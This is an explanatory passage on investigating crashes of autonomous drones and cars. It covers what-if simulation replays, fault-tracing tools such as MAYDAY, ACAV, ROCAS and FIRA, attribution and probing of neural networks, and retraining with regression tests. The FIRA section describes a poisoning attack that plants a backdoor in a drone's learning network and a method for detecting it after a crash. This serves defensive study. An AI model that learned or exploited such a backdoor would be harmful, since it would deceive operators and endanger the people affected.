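The full evaluation covered six vehicles (four real and two simulated), recordings of five drives by automated cars, and 1,194 staged attacks. Choi and colleagues report that the software identified the causes without false positives. However, 1,146 of the attacks added false position data to the five driving recordings. To find the false source, the software mainly compared the positions from two sensors with the known location of the accident. This comparison is useful but much easier than predicting how a drone would have flown with another setting.

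A smaller experiment tested the what-if replays more directly. The researchers flew a real drone around a square in a light breeze while three of its settings changed. They then repeated the route with different combinations of those changes left out, flying each combination five times, and compared these flights with replays of the first flight. The replays followed the real flights closely. This is good evidence that the replays are accurate for calm flights, but a drone close to losing control is harder to predict.

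Across all vehicles and missions, the average position error of the unchanged replays was below 0.73 metres. In a separate set of real flights over an urban area, the largest error in each flight was between 0.2 and 0.49 metres. Even these smaller errors exceed the 15 centimetres needed for the invented accident. The replay resets the simulated vehicle to its recorded position at regular intervals. An investigator can't do that after changing something, because each reset would move the drone back towards the tree. What-if replays are therefore probably less accurate than unchanged ones.

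The estimated disturbance also includes every other error in the model. If a motor delivers less thrust than the controller commanded, the software records the shortfall as wind. If a change makes the drone turn earlier in the replay, the simulator still applies the gust from the original path, even though the air on the new path may have been calmer.

RVPLAYER's drones and rovers used conventional controllers, which work from position, speed and orientation. A simulator can calculate those for any path. The invented drone's network also needs a camera image from every point on the new path, including places where no camera has been.

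### Simulators rebuilt from camera recordings

Several recent systems use recorded video to build a scene that software can render from new viewpoints. *Cam2Sim* does this for road traffic. In its closed-loop mode, a network steers the simulated car using either ordinary computer graphics or images from a model of the recorded scene. Engineers can see which keeps the network's behaviour closer to the original drive.

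In *RECAST* (2026), one driving network had different outcomes in the same scenes depending on how the simulator drew the surrounding vehicles. A badly drawn van in a replay could therefore cause a collision that an investigator would blame on the network.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports two checks of a simulator that generates its camera images with a neural network. In the first, the simulated car followed the path a human driver had taken and got through all 90 test events. The second gave a driving network the simulator's versions of real camera images. Compared with its output on the real images, the network's planned position four seconds ahead shifted by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop stayed the same in 99.0 percent of images.

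These results are encouraging, but the second check relied on real images for comparison, and a what-if replay matters most in places the car never went, where no real images exist. Even 99 percent agreement leaves some doubt about a single accident. If the invented drone's network made a different decision on 1 percent of its images, it would do so about once every three seconds.

*Dash2Sim* (2026) builds closed-loop scenes from ordinary dashcam videos, which could help when a witness has the only recording. It checked whether the recovered paths, objects and separately obtained maps fitted together, and 2,201 scenes from 17 cities scored above 90. That makes the scenes usable, but a car in a consistent scene can still be half a metre from its true position.

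Thin branches would be especially difficult, because they may be blurred or missing in the rebuilt scene. The drone company could fly a camera along the alternative path a day or two later and compare its images with the simulated ones. It could also run the network on both sets of images and see whether the commands agree.

### What-if simulation of road crashes

Car companies have used what-if replay for years to find out what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations that use the real behaviour of everyone on the road up to the takeover, then continue for a few seconds with the automated system in control. Waymo used them to identify potential collisions and near misses and to develop changes to its software. The simulated part is short, so errors have little time to accumulate.

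The starting point also determines which failures count as avoidable. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts each simulation only one reaction time before the failure and tries a modified planner. If the car still crashes, the method treats the failure as irrelevant to the planner's design. This could be too lenient. Half a second before the impact, the invented drone is 6 metres from the tree and may be unable to avoid it, but it would have been able to if it had approached the corner more slowly.

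A replay can also mislead if other road users do not react to the change being tested. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle keeps to its predetermined path whatever the automated car does. If the automated car brakes earlier than it did in the real crash, a human driver behind it would probably brake too, but the simulated driver continues and hits it. This would make earlier braking look like a cause of collisions. The replay could also miss a collision if a real driver would have swerved into the car's new path but the simulated driver stays in lane.

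A better replay would include drivers who react. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) divides crashes into four stages: forming an intention, noticing the risk, the emergency response and the collision. Its generated crashes matched the timing and braking of real ones better than those of competing methods. The simulated drivers are therefore realistic on average, but a particular driver might have reacted differently, so an investigator should try a range of reactions and report whether the conclusion changes.

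Some researchers start from written reports when there is no usable log. *CrashAgent* (2025) uses AI to rebuild crashes from the descriptions and diagrams in US government reports. It then identifies who was responsible and changes the car's behaviour so that the collision doesn't happen. The published examples resemble the diagrams, but many speeds and distances would fit the same diagram, so a reconstruction can suggest possible causes but can't show which one is correct.

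### Replaying the invented drone 200 times

Suppose the investigator has rebuilt the street and estimated the gust from the flight log. An unchanged replay with the best estimates stays within 15 centimetres of the real path and hits the branch. But the gust strength and image timing are uncertain, so the investigator runs 100 replays that vary both within their margins of error. The drone hits the branch in 62 of them. In the rest, the gust is a little weaker or the network corrects the drone's course just in time.

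The investigator then runs another 100 replays in which the images arrive without the 100-millisecond delay and everything else varies as before. This time the drone crashes in 8. The difference is 54 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 100) = 0.11

The interval therefore runs from about 43 to 65 points. In the simulator, the late images clearly make this crash much more likely.

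A single pair of replays would have been poor evidence. If the delay had no effect and the drone crashed 62 percent of the time either way, there would still be a 24 percent chance (0.62 × 0.38) of seeing a crash with the delay and none without it.

The real drone flew only once, so nobody can observe what it would have done if the images had arrived on time. But the two crash rates imply that at most 8 of every 62 crashes with late images would have happened anyway, so at least 54 of them, or 87 percent, would not have happened without the delay. Because the number of replays was limited, that minimum could be as low as about 75 percent. If the simulator is accurate, the delay was very probably a necessary cause of the real accident.

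The interval covers only chance variation between replays. Running 10,000 replays of each kind would narrow the margin to about one point but would not correct an error in the modeled gust. The investigator should repeat the comparison with other plausible wind models and images. If the difference falls from 54 points to 10 under one of them, the report should give both figures.

The result also doesn't rule out the other possible causes. The gust may have been just as necessary as the delay, which the investigator can test by removing the gust and restoring the delay. The replays don't show why the images were late. Eight crashes in 100 is still far too many for a delivery route, which suggests that the path is too close to the tree for such gusts even when the camera works.

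When two factors are each enough to cause the failure, removing one at a time misses both, so the investigator also needs to remove factors in pairs. Five suspected factors give 16 versions to replay: the unchanged episode, five single removals and ten pairs. At 100 replays per version and five seconds per replay, the 1,600 replays would take a little over two hours.

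## Tracing the cause through the software and the neural network

The replays of the invented drone accident suggest that late images caused the crash, but they don't show which component delayed them. It could have been the camera, the software that shrinks each image, or the connection between the two computers. An investigator works backwards from the symptom, comparing each component's inputs with its outputs. If the resizing software received an image on time and passed it on 100 milliseconds late, the investigator can stop there.

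Tracing a failure is harder when the neural network may have caused it. If the network received a good image on time and still gave a bad command, the investigator has to search inside it, where there are no lines of code to read. Researchers have built tools for examining both ordinary software and neural networks, but the tools for ordinary software are more mature.

### MAYDAY: from a deviation to a region of code

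*From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents MAYDAY, a tool for finding programming errors in a drone's autopilot. It was built for ArduPilot, which divides its work among a chain of controllers. One compares the drone's position with the desired position and calculates a desired velocity. The next compares the actual velocity with the desired one and calculates a desired acceleration, and so on down to the motors. The normal flight log contains each controller's target and measurement.

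The normal log doesn't show which instructions the autopilot executed, so MAYDAY has to modify the program before the flight to record them. It analyses the source code to find the instructions that connect each value in the chain to the next, then adds logging to about 40 percent of the program's basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions that always execute together.

MAYDAY searches backwards from a crash for the controller that went wrong first. This is the one whose measurement first drifted away from its target and stayed away, or whose target first departed from the mission command. It then works out how the error arose. For example, if the measured velocity disagrees with the velocity implied by the measured accelerations, the software that processes sensor data is suspect. If the two agree, a changed setting or a faulty calculation is more likely. Finally, MAYDAY follows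 the affected values back through the execution log and lists the code that handled them.

In one simulated accident, an operator raised a drone's horizontal velocity gain after it picked up a parcel. The drone flew north normally, turned east as planned, and crashed. The gain multiplies the velocity error, so it had almost no effect while the drone held a constant speed and the error was close to zero. MAYDAY found that the velocity controllers first deviated in cycle 23,267 of the control loop and traced the problem to the gain change in cycle 13,938. It returned 34 basic blocks, or 89 lines of code, which included the bug. The program accepted any gain without checking whether it was safe.

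Another drone slowed to 15 centimetres per second to film a landscape and then ignored every command to speed up. The autopilot was supposed to reject requests for less than 20 centimetres per second, but because of a wrong variable name, it checked the current speed limit instead of the requested one. It therefore accepted the request for 15, then rejected every later request because the current limit was below 20.

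Kim and colleagues tested MAYDAY on ten simulated accidents caused by real ArduPilot bugs. In all ten cases, the code MAYDAY returned contained the bug and was no longer than 137 lines. MAYDAY left 7 to 50 basic blocks to search, while a simpler method that used neither the execution log nor the chain of controllers left 4,084 to 5,425.

A real quadrotor handled the extra logging without any autopilot task missing its deadline. The logging produced up to 1.3 GB in 30 minutes, slightly more than the invented drone's entire record with compressed video. It lengthened the autopilot's tasks by an average of 3.3 percent of the time available for them.

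MAYDAY needs the source code and an intact log, and it doesn't cover broken parts or spoofed sensors. It also assumes that the bug is in the control program, which may be why it pointed to the wrong code in the RVPLAYER example. In the invented accident, it could show whether the flight controller followed the network's commands. If the drone turned as commanded, the cause lies upstream of the flight controller, where MAYDAY has no targets to compare or code to search.

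### ACAV: reducing a drive to the moments that matter

Self-driving software often consists of modules that exchange messages. Perception detects other road users, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control follows it. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings of these messages to work out which module went wrong, without needing the source code.

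ACAV first shortens the recording. It divides the recording into 0.08-second frames and describes each frame by the road layout, the nearby road users and the car's plan. It starts a new segment where enough of this description changes, and discards segments in which the car was mostly far from junctions, crossings, stop signs and other road users. In one example, this cut 17 seconds of recording to 4 seconds.

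Next, ACAV flags frames that break rules based on California's traffic laws and driver's handbook, such as a decision to overtake at a junction. For each flagged frame, it compares the car's plan with what the other road users did next, which it can read from the rest of the recording. It then checks for the following errors in order:

- The car had decided that it could ignore the other vehicle.
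- The plan avoided the vehicle's predicted path but not its real one.
- The predictions were right, but the car made a risky decision or planned an unsafe speed.
- The plan was safe, but the car did not follow it, for example because it skidded.

In the shortened example, the car overtook one vehicle at a junction because it had failed to predict the path of another. By the time it predicted that path correctly, it was travelling at 39 km/h and was less than 14 metres, or about 1.3 seconds, from the second vehicle. It decided to yield but couldn't stop in time.

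Sun and colleagues ran ACAV on 110 simulated accidents involving Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. It found at least one cause in 103 of them (93.64 percent). It also reported loss of control 103 times. If that figure counts accidents, every explained accident received this label, so the label doesn't help in deciding what to repair. The more informative labels were unsafe speed planning (67 times), a wrongly predicted path (51), a wrongly ignored vehicle (26) and a poor driving decision (17).

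A second test is more convincing because the researchers inserted faults into Apollo and so knew the causes in advance. They collected 1,206 accidents. ACAV correctly identified the cause in 96.44 percent of accidents that began with a prediction error and 85.73 percent of those that began with a planning error.

ACAV's shortening discards some critical frames. Sun and colleagues' results table shows that it removed 62.23 percent of the recordings with a recall of 94.41 percent, which means that it lost about one critical frame in 18, although their introduction says it lost none. The method would also tend to discard early causes. If a setting change like the one in MAYDAY's parcel flight happened on an empty road, ACAV would probably remove that part of the recording.

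ACAV also depends on the data in the modules' messages. When Sun and colleagues applied it to Autoware, another driving system, two message fields were missing, so ACAV could not detect wrongly ignored vehicles or poor driving decisions. It would have even less data to examine if a single network turned images directly into steering commands.

ACAV also does not rerun the accident. It can show that a prediction was wrong shortly before a collision, but not that the error caused the collision, because the car might have been going too fast to stop even with a correct prediction.

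### ROCAS: changing the scene and then the settings

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness by rerunning accidents in a simulator with one thing changed. In its main example, a car run by LAV, a research driving system, stops in the middle of a roundabout for no obvious reason. One of LAV's neural networks estimates the probability that the car should brake, and the program brakes whenever this estimate exceeds 0.1. A red truck ahead looks enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimate to about 0.2.

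ROCAS finds the cause in four steps:

1. It replays the accident from the recorded positions of the car and other road users.
2. It leaves the software alone and searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident. Here, removing the truck is enough.
3. It compares the messages from the accident with those from the accident-free run to find the module that behaved differently first.
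4. It restores the original surroundings and searches for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the accident. Raising the braking threshold to 0.5 gets the car through the roundabout, while changing its maximum speed does not.

Both searches penalise changes that alter the traffic or the car's earlier path. Without this penalty, ROCAS could trivially prevent any accident by leaving the car parked.

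The third step saves time because Apollo has more than 1,100 settings. ROCAS scores the difference between two messages from 0 to 1 by averaging over their parts. If two plans name the same lane but differ in one of four path points, the lane scores 0, the path scores 0.25, and the message scores 0.125. Even identical runs differ slightly, so ROCAS checks for a sudden rise in the score rather than any difference.

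The test set contains 144 accidents of 12 types, whose causes earlier studies had confirmed. Feng and colleagues report that ROCAS can precisely identify the responsible setting for each accident. However, three types, all involving Apollo, account for 116 of the accidents. The other nine types have two to five cases each, so there is less evidence for them.

Because ROCAS intervenes, it provides better evidence of cause than ACAV does, at least within the simulator. But even if changing a setting could have prevented an accident, the original setting was not necessarily wrong. The network in the example estimated a 20 percent chance that the car should brake for a truck that posed no danger. If it had estimated 2 percent, the car would have driven on with the original threshold. The accident therefore depended on both the network's weights and the threshold, but ROCAS can't identify the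 weights as a cause because it changes only settings.

A threshold of 0.5 might also make the car ignore a real red light that the network rates at 0.3. An engineer who based the repair on the tool's answer could remove the false alarm but create a worse fault.

### FIRA: investigating a network that was lost with the drone

None of these tools can help if the drone is lost in a lake and its network was still learning when it crashed. The company has a copy of the weights from before take-off, but not the ones that produced the last command. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) proposes transmitting enough information during the flight to reconstruct the final weights.

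They focus mainly on sabotage. In their example, a military drone follows enemy tanks and learns from the images it collects. The enemy puts a mark on the tanks, and the network gradually learns to rely on it. When the enemy removes the mark, the drone loses its target. This is a poisoning attack, in which someone feeds a learning network misleading examples. The result is a backdoor, a hidden association the attacker can exploit later.

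#### One graph for the firmware and the network

Before the flight, FIRA builds a graph of how information can travel through the drone. It analyses the compiled firmware, without source code, to find the modules and the messages they exchange. In the four firmware versions tested, it found between 400 and 609 modules.

The network is harder to include because it has too many neurons to draw individually. Huang and colleagues used MobileNetV2, a compact image-recognition network built from convolutional layers. Each layer applies a set of filters to the image, and each filter responds to a particular visual pattern. FIRA groups the neurons that belong to each filter, then uses test images to score how strongly each group contributes to each of the network's possible answers, such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle".

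Finally, FIRA connects the camera's messages to the first layer of neuron groups, and the last layer to the modules that receive the network's outputs. The graph then runs from the camera through the network to the motors. It shows which parts can influence each other, whereas a Why-Because graph shows which events were necessary for the accident.

#### Sending only some of the weights

A long-range drone radio typically carries 0.25 to 5 megabits per second. One large layer of the network has 960 neuron groups of 5,760 bytes each, or 5.5 MB in total. At 0.1 megabits per second, the lowest rate in the tests, sending that layer once would take more than seven minutes.

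FIRA therefore sends only the groups with the highest scores, mostly from the deeper layers, and adjusts their number to the available bandwidth. It also sends data from the other modules, more often from those with many connections and rapidly changing values. It leaves out steady motor readings until they change.

At the lowest rate, FIRA sends about 70 groups. Huang and colleagues report that this takes 1.8 seconds on average, but by their other figures it would take 32 seconds to send the 403 KB at 0.1 megabits per second. Perhaps the transfer was compressed or used a faster link. The difference matters because a drone could learn something new and crash within 32 seconds, leaving investigators with outdated weights.

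#### Reconstruction after the crash

After the crash, FIRA looks for the moment when the motor values became abnormal. It traces the messages backwards through the graph and ignores any path without activity in the relevant period. A typical path runs from the camera through the network and the attitude controller to the motors and includes about eight modules.

If the network is on this path, FIRA inserts the transmitted groups into the copy from before take-off. An existing backdoor scanner then checks whether the reconstructed network has learned to confuse one category with another, such as an obstacle with a clear path.

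Huang and colleagues simulated four kinds of failure: choosing an unsafe landing place, missing an obstacle, mistaking the drone's location and losing a target. They combined these with four firmware versions and three bandwidths, which gave 48 crashes. FIRA correctly attributed 46 of them, or 95.8 percent. Each combination of failure and firmware appears at three bandwidths, so the crashes are not fully independent, and the percentage is more uncertain than it would be with 48 independent crashes.

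In one of the two misses, the network had learned so many wrong associations about landing pads that the lowest bandwidth was not enough to reveal the one behind the crash. The other miss shows that more data can make the result worse. FIRA detected the poisoning of a target-following network with about 70 groups and with about 150, but not with about 100. Huang and colleagues explain that many of the additional groups behaved normally and hid the signs of poisoning.

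The paper also gives two other success rates. The first, 97.9 percent (47 of 48), seems to count every case in which FIRA detected poisoning, even if it missed the association that caused the crash. The second, 91.6 percent for attribution, doesn't match the 46 correct cases.

#### No crashes with a clean network

Huang and colleagues state in their abstract that a backdoored network caused the crash in every case. They did not test FIRA on a drone that crashed because of wind, a failed motor or an ordinary mistake by a clean network. A program that attributed every crash to a backdoored network, without examining any data, would therefore have been right all 48 times, although it could not have identified the association responsible.

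The tests don't show how often FIRA would attribute a failure to a neural network that didn't cause it. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0.82 percent, but this rate covers modules that FIRA wrongly identified in the firmware.

That rate could matter more than the 95.8 percent. If five of 100 lost drones crashed because of a poisoned network, FIRA would probably identify all five or miss one. If it also flagged 10 percent of the 95 clean networks, that would add nine or ten false positives, about two-thirds of all the networks it flagged. At 1 percent, there would be only about one false positive.

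The researchers did compare clean and poisoned networks on images. The table shows how often the attacker's mark fooled the reconstructed network in tests with one of the firmware versions:

| Mission | Groups sent, out of 960 | Before poisoning | After poisoning | After poisoning, with all groups sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 140 to 320 | 0% | 14 to 24% | 82% |
| Obstacle avoidance | 70 to 140 | 2% | 16 to 22% | 61% |
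| Finding its location | 72 to 150 | 0% | 14 to 19% | 56% |
| Following a target | 70 to 140 | 2 to 3% | 11 to 19% | 96% |

The partial reconstructions clearly retain traces of the poisoning. The guide to FIRA's published code, *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026), also includes a clean network updated with clean data. But these tests cover image recognition, and the guide lists no crashes with a clean network. To measure false alarms, the researchers would have to make drones with clean networks crash for many different reasons and run the whole procedure on each crash.

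Even a correct finding of poisoning would not prove that it caused the crash. A network that steers a drone is usually on the path from the camera to the motors, whether or not it made a mistake. If a gust throws a drone with a poisoned network into a tree, FIRA could find both the path and the poisoning and wrongly attribute the crash to the poisoning. An investigator could test this by replaying the crash in a simulator with the clean weights from before take-off. If the drone still crashes, the poisoning was probably not necessary.

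Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that all the flights were simulated and that FIRA selects the neuron groups before take-off, so it may miss groups that become important as the network learns. They suggest extending FIRA to transformers, the type of network used in most VLAs, but have not tested this.

### Which part of the image mattered?

The hypothetical drone's network did not learn in flight, so investigators can identify its weights by their hash and run it as often as they like. The drone still hit the branch in 8 of the 100 replays in which images arrived on time. Suppose that in those 8 replays the network received a clear image but did not command a turn away from the branch. Investigators would then want to know whether the branch influenced the command at all.

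Input attribution gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the network's output. One common method, integrated gradients, compares the real image x with a neutral baseline image x′, often a black one. If F is the commanded turn rate, the score of pixel i is

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The software scores each pixel by fading gradually from the baseline image to the real one, averaging how sensitive the turn rate is to that pixel along the way, and multiplying the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. The scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the turn rates commanded for the two images. FIRA scores its neuron groups with a related method.

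The choice of baseline can determine which pixels score highly. Suppose the dark branch has a brightness of 0.05 and the sky 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. The branch's pixels differ from a black baseline by only 0.05, so if the network is equally sensitive to both, each branch pixel gets one-eighteenth of the score of a sky pixel. With a baseline the colour of the sky, the sky scores zero and only the branch has a nonzero score. An investigator who looked only at the map made with the black baseline might conclude that the branch had not affected the network's output.

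Some attribution maps are even less trustworthy. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that certain methods still produced similar maps. Such a map can convincingly outline the objects in an image without explaining what the network learned about them.

A better test than a coloured map is to change the image and rerun the network. The investigator can paint over the branch with the surrounding sky. If the command stays the same, the branch had no influence on it. She can then make the branch thicker until the drone turns. If it turns only when the branch is three pixels wide, a branch 2 centimetres thick would have to be about 2 metres away (320 × 0.02 / 3). At 12 metres per second, that leaves less than 0.2 seconds to avoid it, which would explain the crash. Painted images can look unnatural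 to a network, though, so she should try several ways of editing them.

Recent evidence from robot controllers also favours changing the input. Abbas and Seraj's rewording experiment showed that the position of one phrase caused most of the early releases they studied. A score for each word could only have suggested this. FIRA's published code includes an optional program for scoring pixels, which Huang and colleagues write is not a key contribution. The program shows which image regions are associated with an answer, but someone would still have to alter those regions to test their effect.

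### What was happening inside the network?

If the branch made no difference to the command, the network may have failed to detect it, or it may have detected it and failed to act. Reviewers often can't tell these perception and action-generation failures apart, but examining the network's internal activations is one way to do so.

The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the activations. An engineer collects activations from images with and without branches and trains the probe to distinguish them. If the probe can't detect the branch in the crash images, perception probably failed. If it can, the information was present, but the network may not have used it, since activations may also encode details that don't affect steering, such as a cloud's shape.

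Most failure detectors find signals associated with failure without establishing its cause. In *SAFE*, the activations from failed runs form a cluster, which might reflect the cause of the failures, their consequences or just an unusual camera view. Another monitor explains failures using sparse internal features that are easier to interpret, but showing that these features cause failures would still require changing them and checking whether the controller's behavior changes.

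Activation patching is one way to change the network's activations. The investigator runs the network on an image with a thick branch, which makes the drone turn, and on the same image with a thin branch, which does not. She then copies one layer's activations from the first run into the second. If the drone now turns, that layer contains enough information to cause the turn. She can repeat this for each layer to find where the response to the thin branch is lost.

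Some evidence suggests that such interventions work on robots. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, identified internal directions related to concepts such as speed. Strengthening these directions changed the behaviour of VLAs in simulation and on a real robot arm, without retraining. This shows that the directions can influence movement, but not that they caused a particular failure, because large enough changes to many parts of a network will alter what the robot does. An investigator should compare the effect with that of equally large random changes.

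FIRA's image tests can also be read as an intervention, because they transplant weights from a poisoned network into a clean one. For the target-following network, transplanting 70 of the 960 groups made the attacker's mark work 11 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for all 960. These 70 groups therefore contribute to the backdoor, but most of the effect depends on the rest. Transplanting 70 random groups would show whether FIRA's scores had picked out the important ones.

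### Which training examples were responsible?

The network's weights came from its training data, so an investigator may also want to know which examples led it to fly past thin branches. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the network and see what changes. Testing each of 100,000 examples this way would take 100,000 training runs.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a network trained on n examples, removing example z changes an output f by approximately

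Δf ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ is the set of weights and L(z, θ) is the network's error on that example. The first gradient, ∇f, describes how the output depends on each weight, and the second, ∇L, describes how the example pulls on each weight. H is a table of how the total training error curves as pairs of weights change. For the VLA with 3.35 billion weights, this table would have about 11 billion billion entries, so practical methods use rough approximations of it.

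*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robots that learn from human demonstrations. It starts with recordings of the trained robot's successful and failed attempts, and estimates how much each demonstration encouraged the actions in them. A demonstration gains credit if it encouraged actions that led to success and loses credit if it encouraged actions that led to failure.

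The researchers then retrained networks on the demonstrations that CUPID selected. On a simulated benchmark, less than a third of the data was enough for state-of-the-art results, and they report similar gains on real robots. Retraining is an intervention, so this is good evidence that the selected demonstrations, as a group, affect performance. It is weaker evidence about a single accident, because a demonstration can rank as harmful on average and still have played no part in that failure.

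Influence methods also can't identify missing training data, because they rank only examples that exist. This matters for the invented drone, since one of the five explanations was that its training images contained few thin, bare branches. CUPID can help choose among newly collected demonstrations, but only after somebody has thought to collect them.

Cowling's experiment with the pause at the start of the demonstrations comes closer to showing what caused a specific failure, because he changed one property of the training data and retrained. But the results also varied between networks trained on the same uncut recordings, so the result from a single retrained network could have been misleading.

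An investigator should therefore train several networks on the original data and several on the corrected data. Suppose the correction has no effect and half of all the networks fail by chance. With two networks of each kind, there is a 1 in 6 chance that both original networks fail and both corrected ones succeed. With five of each, the chance that all the original networks fail and all the corrected ones succeed is 1 in 252.

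## Correcting the fault and checking that the correction works

Suppose the investigator of the invented drone accident finds that the image-shrinking software sometimes delayed images by 100 milliseconds. Repairing that software is an obvious correction, but the drone still hit the branch in 8 of the 100 replays in which images arrived on time. The company therefore has to decide what else to change and then check whether the changes work.

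### Choosing a correction

| Correction | When it fits | In the invented accident | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a sensor or code | The investigator has found a specific defect | Stop the software from holding images back | Leaves causes that nobody has found |
| Narrow the operating conditions | The cause is unknown, or a repair will take time | Plan paths at least 3 metres from trees | Fewer or slower deliveries |
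| Add a guard | The danger is easier to detect than to prevent | Slow down when images are late | The guard may fail, or act when it shouldn't |
| Change the operator's procedure | A person has the information and the time to act | Check the gust forecast before take-off | People forget or get too busy |
| Retrain the network | The network received a good input and gave a bad command | Add training images of thin, bare branches | Other behaviour may get worse |

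A repair is usually the easiest correction to check, because an engineer can measure the image delay before and after. For the crashes that remain, the best option is probably to move the path to 3 metres from the tree, because the drone would then miss the branch even if it turned late and the gust hit it.

Narrowing the operating conditions also gives developers time to find and fix a fault. NHTSA records from 2026 show that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, restricted freeway driving until it could find the root causes of a series of incidents. It started installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways nine days later. NHTSA also says Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it was still developing a remedy for cars that drove into standing water.

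A guard that slows the drone when its latest camera image is too old needs a threshold that allows for an occasional lost image. The camera takes an image every 33 milliseconds, so if one goes missing, the latest can be 67 milliseconds old. A guard set to 50 milliseconds would react to every lost image. One set to 80 milliseconds would tolerate a single lost image and still catch the delay that contributed to the crash.

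Changing the procedure would help only before take-off, because an operator can't react to a branch that is half a second away. Retraining makes sense if the network overlooks thin branches in good images, since nobody can write a simple rule that recognises every branch. But retraining also has the least predictable side effects of the possible corrections.

### How retraining can damage other behaviour

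All of a network's behaviour depends on the same weights, so training that corrects one command can alter others. In a toy network with a single weight, the drone's turn rate is that weight multiplied by the contrast of an object's edge. A thin branch has a contrast of 0.2, so with a weight of 100 the drone turns at 20 degrees per second, which is too slow to avoid a crash. Training on the crash raises the weight to 300 and the turn rate to 60 degrees per second. But it also raises the turn rate for a shadow with a contrast of 0.3 from 30 to 90 degrees per second.

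A real network has enough weights to distinguish branches from shadows, but it will learn the difference only if its training data contain both. If the company trains it repeatedly on the last 30 images before the crash, the network may learn to turn at that street corner. It would then pass a replay of the accident but still hit a similar branch elsewhere. It is safer to collect images of thin branches from many streets and mix them with the original training data, so that training still penalizes mistakes on everything else.

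A network that learns by imitation would learn to imitate the crash if the company added the crash recording to its training data. Somebody has to supply better commands instead, for example by flying the drone past similar branches by hand.

Zheng and colleagues found another use for failed attempts. They gave a VLA two action generators, one trained on successes and one on failures. When the robot chooses a movement, the software steers it away from what the failure generator proposes. They report higher success rates on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The average success rate can rise even if one behaviour gets worse, so a company would need to check each task separately.

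### Turning the episode into a regression test

A regression test is a test that engineers rerun after every change to check that an old fault has not returned and that nothing else has broken. To make one from the drone accident, the company saves everything the replay needs, including the images, the starting position, the wind estimate and the image delays. It also has to define a pass, which should require the drone to reach the end of the street and stay at least 1 metre from every obstacle. Requiring only "no collision" is too weak, because a drone that hovers at the start of the street would pass.

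The saved case tests only one branch on one afternoon. Engineers can make varied copies by changing the branch's thickness, the sunlight, the strength and timing of the gust, and the image delay. They can also mirror the street to put the branch on the other side.

Some cases must stay out of training, or a network could pass the test by memorising them. The company should hold out whole streets and flights rather than individual images, because consecutive images are nearly identical and a network trained on one has in effect been trained on the next. Once engineers have adjusted the training to fix failures in the held-out cases, they need new cases for testing.

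A single pass says very little when outcomes vary. With punctual images, the old network already got past the branch in 92 of 100 replays, so it would pass ten replays in a row 43 percent of the time (0.92¹⁰). The company therefore has to compare pass rates. Suppose it runs 1,000 replays of each kind, counting any flight without a collision as a pass so that the results are comparable with the earlier replays:

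| Test cases | Old weights | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| The saved accident | 92% | 100% |
| Varied copies used in training | 90% | 99% |
| Varied copies kept out of training | 90% | 91% |
| Ordinary streets | 99.5% | 97% |

The company should keep the old weights. The first two rows alone seem to support releasing the new ones, but the third suggests that the network has mostly memorised its training cases, and the fourth suggests that it now crashes six times as often on ordinary streets.

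Engineers also need to set the required pass rate before they run the tests. Suppose there are 200 saved cases, and a good network passes each of them 99 percent of the time. If each case is run once, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one fails (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Engineers who regularly see such failures will be tempted to rerun the test until it passes, which would hide real faults too. If they run each case 100 times and require at least 94 passes, a good network has about a 1.4 percent chance of failing any of the 200 cases.

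### Linking a failure to the version that followed

If a second drone hit a branch months later, an investigator would want to know whether the first accident led to new training data, which weights were trained on that data and which tests those weights passed. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes an open-source system that records this information for robot laboratories.

The record is a graph that connects each attempt at a task to what the laboratory did with it. AI agents review the recording and note whether the attempt succeeded, where it failed and whether it is fit for training. People check uncertain cases. Before training starts, the system freezes the list of selected recordings in a "dataset lock". After training, it links the new weights to that lock, the previous weights and the version of the training code. Test results lead to a decision to release the weights, hold them, go back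 to an older version or collect more data. Failures in those tests determine what the next recordings should contain.

An investigator can follow these links from a bad command back to the recordings used to train the weights, or from a faulty recording, such as Cowling's demonstrations with the pause at the start, to every network trained on it. The links average 68 KB per attempt, compared with about 73 MB of raw data.

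The system depends on accurate reviews, because a failed attempt that enters the training data teaches the robot to fail. The researchers tested the reviews on 500 attempts at 25 tasks. Experts had judged 194 of the attempts unfit for training. The full system admitted about four of these, while a vision-language model that simply watched the videos admitted about 31. The full system identified the stage at which an attempt failed in 88 percent of cases, close to the 91 percent agreement between human reviewers.

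In a second experiment, robots learned to stack cubes and open a drawer. After each of three rounds of tests, a planner chose what the next 30 demonstrations should show. For stacking, the system first asked for unfamiliar grasp positions, then for better centring before release, and then for examples of the release itself. The table gives the success rates in the final tests:

| Who or what chose the new demonstrations | Stacking | Drawer |
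|---|---|---|
| Nobody (network before the three rounds) | 25% | 27% |
| Random choice | 37% | 38% |
| The system without its memory of earlier rounds | 70% | 67% |
| The full system | 83% | 79% |
| Human expert | 87% | 81% |

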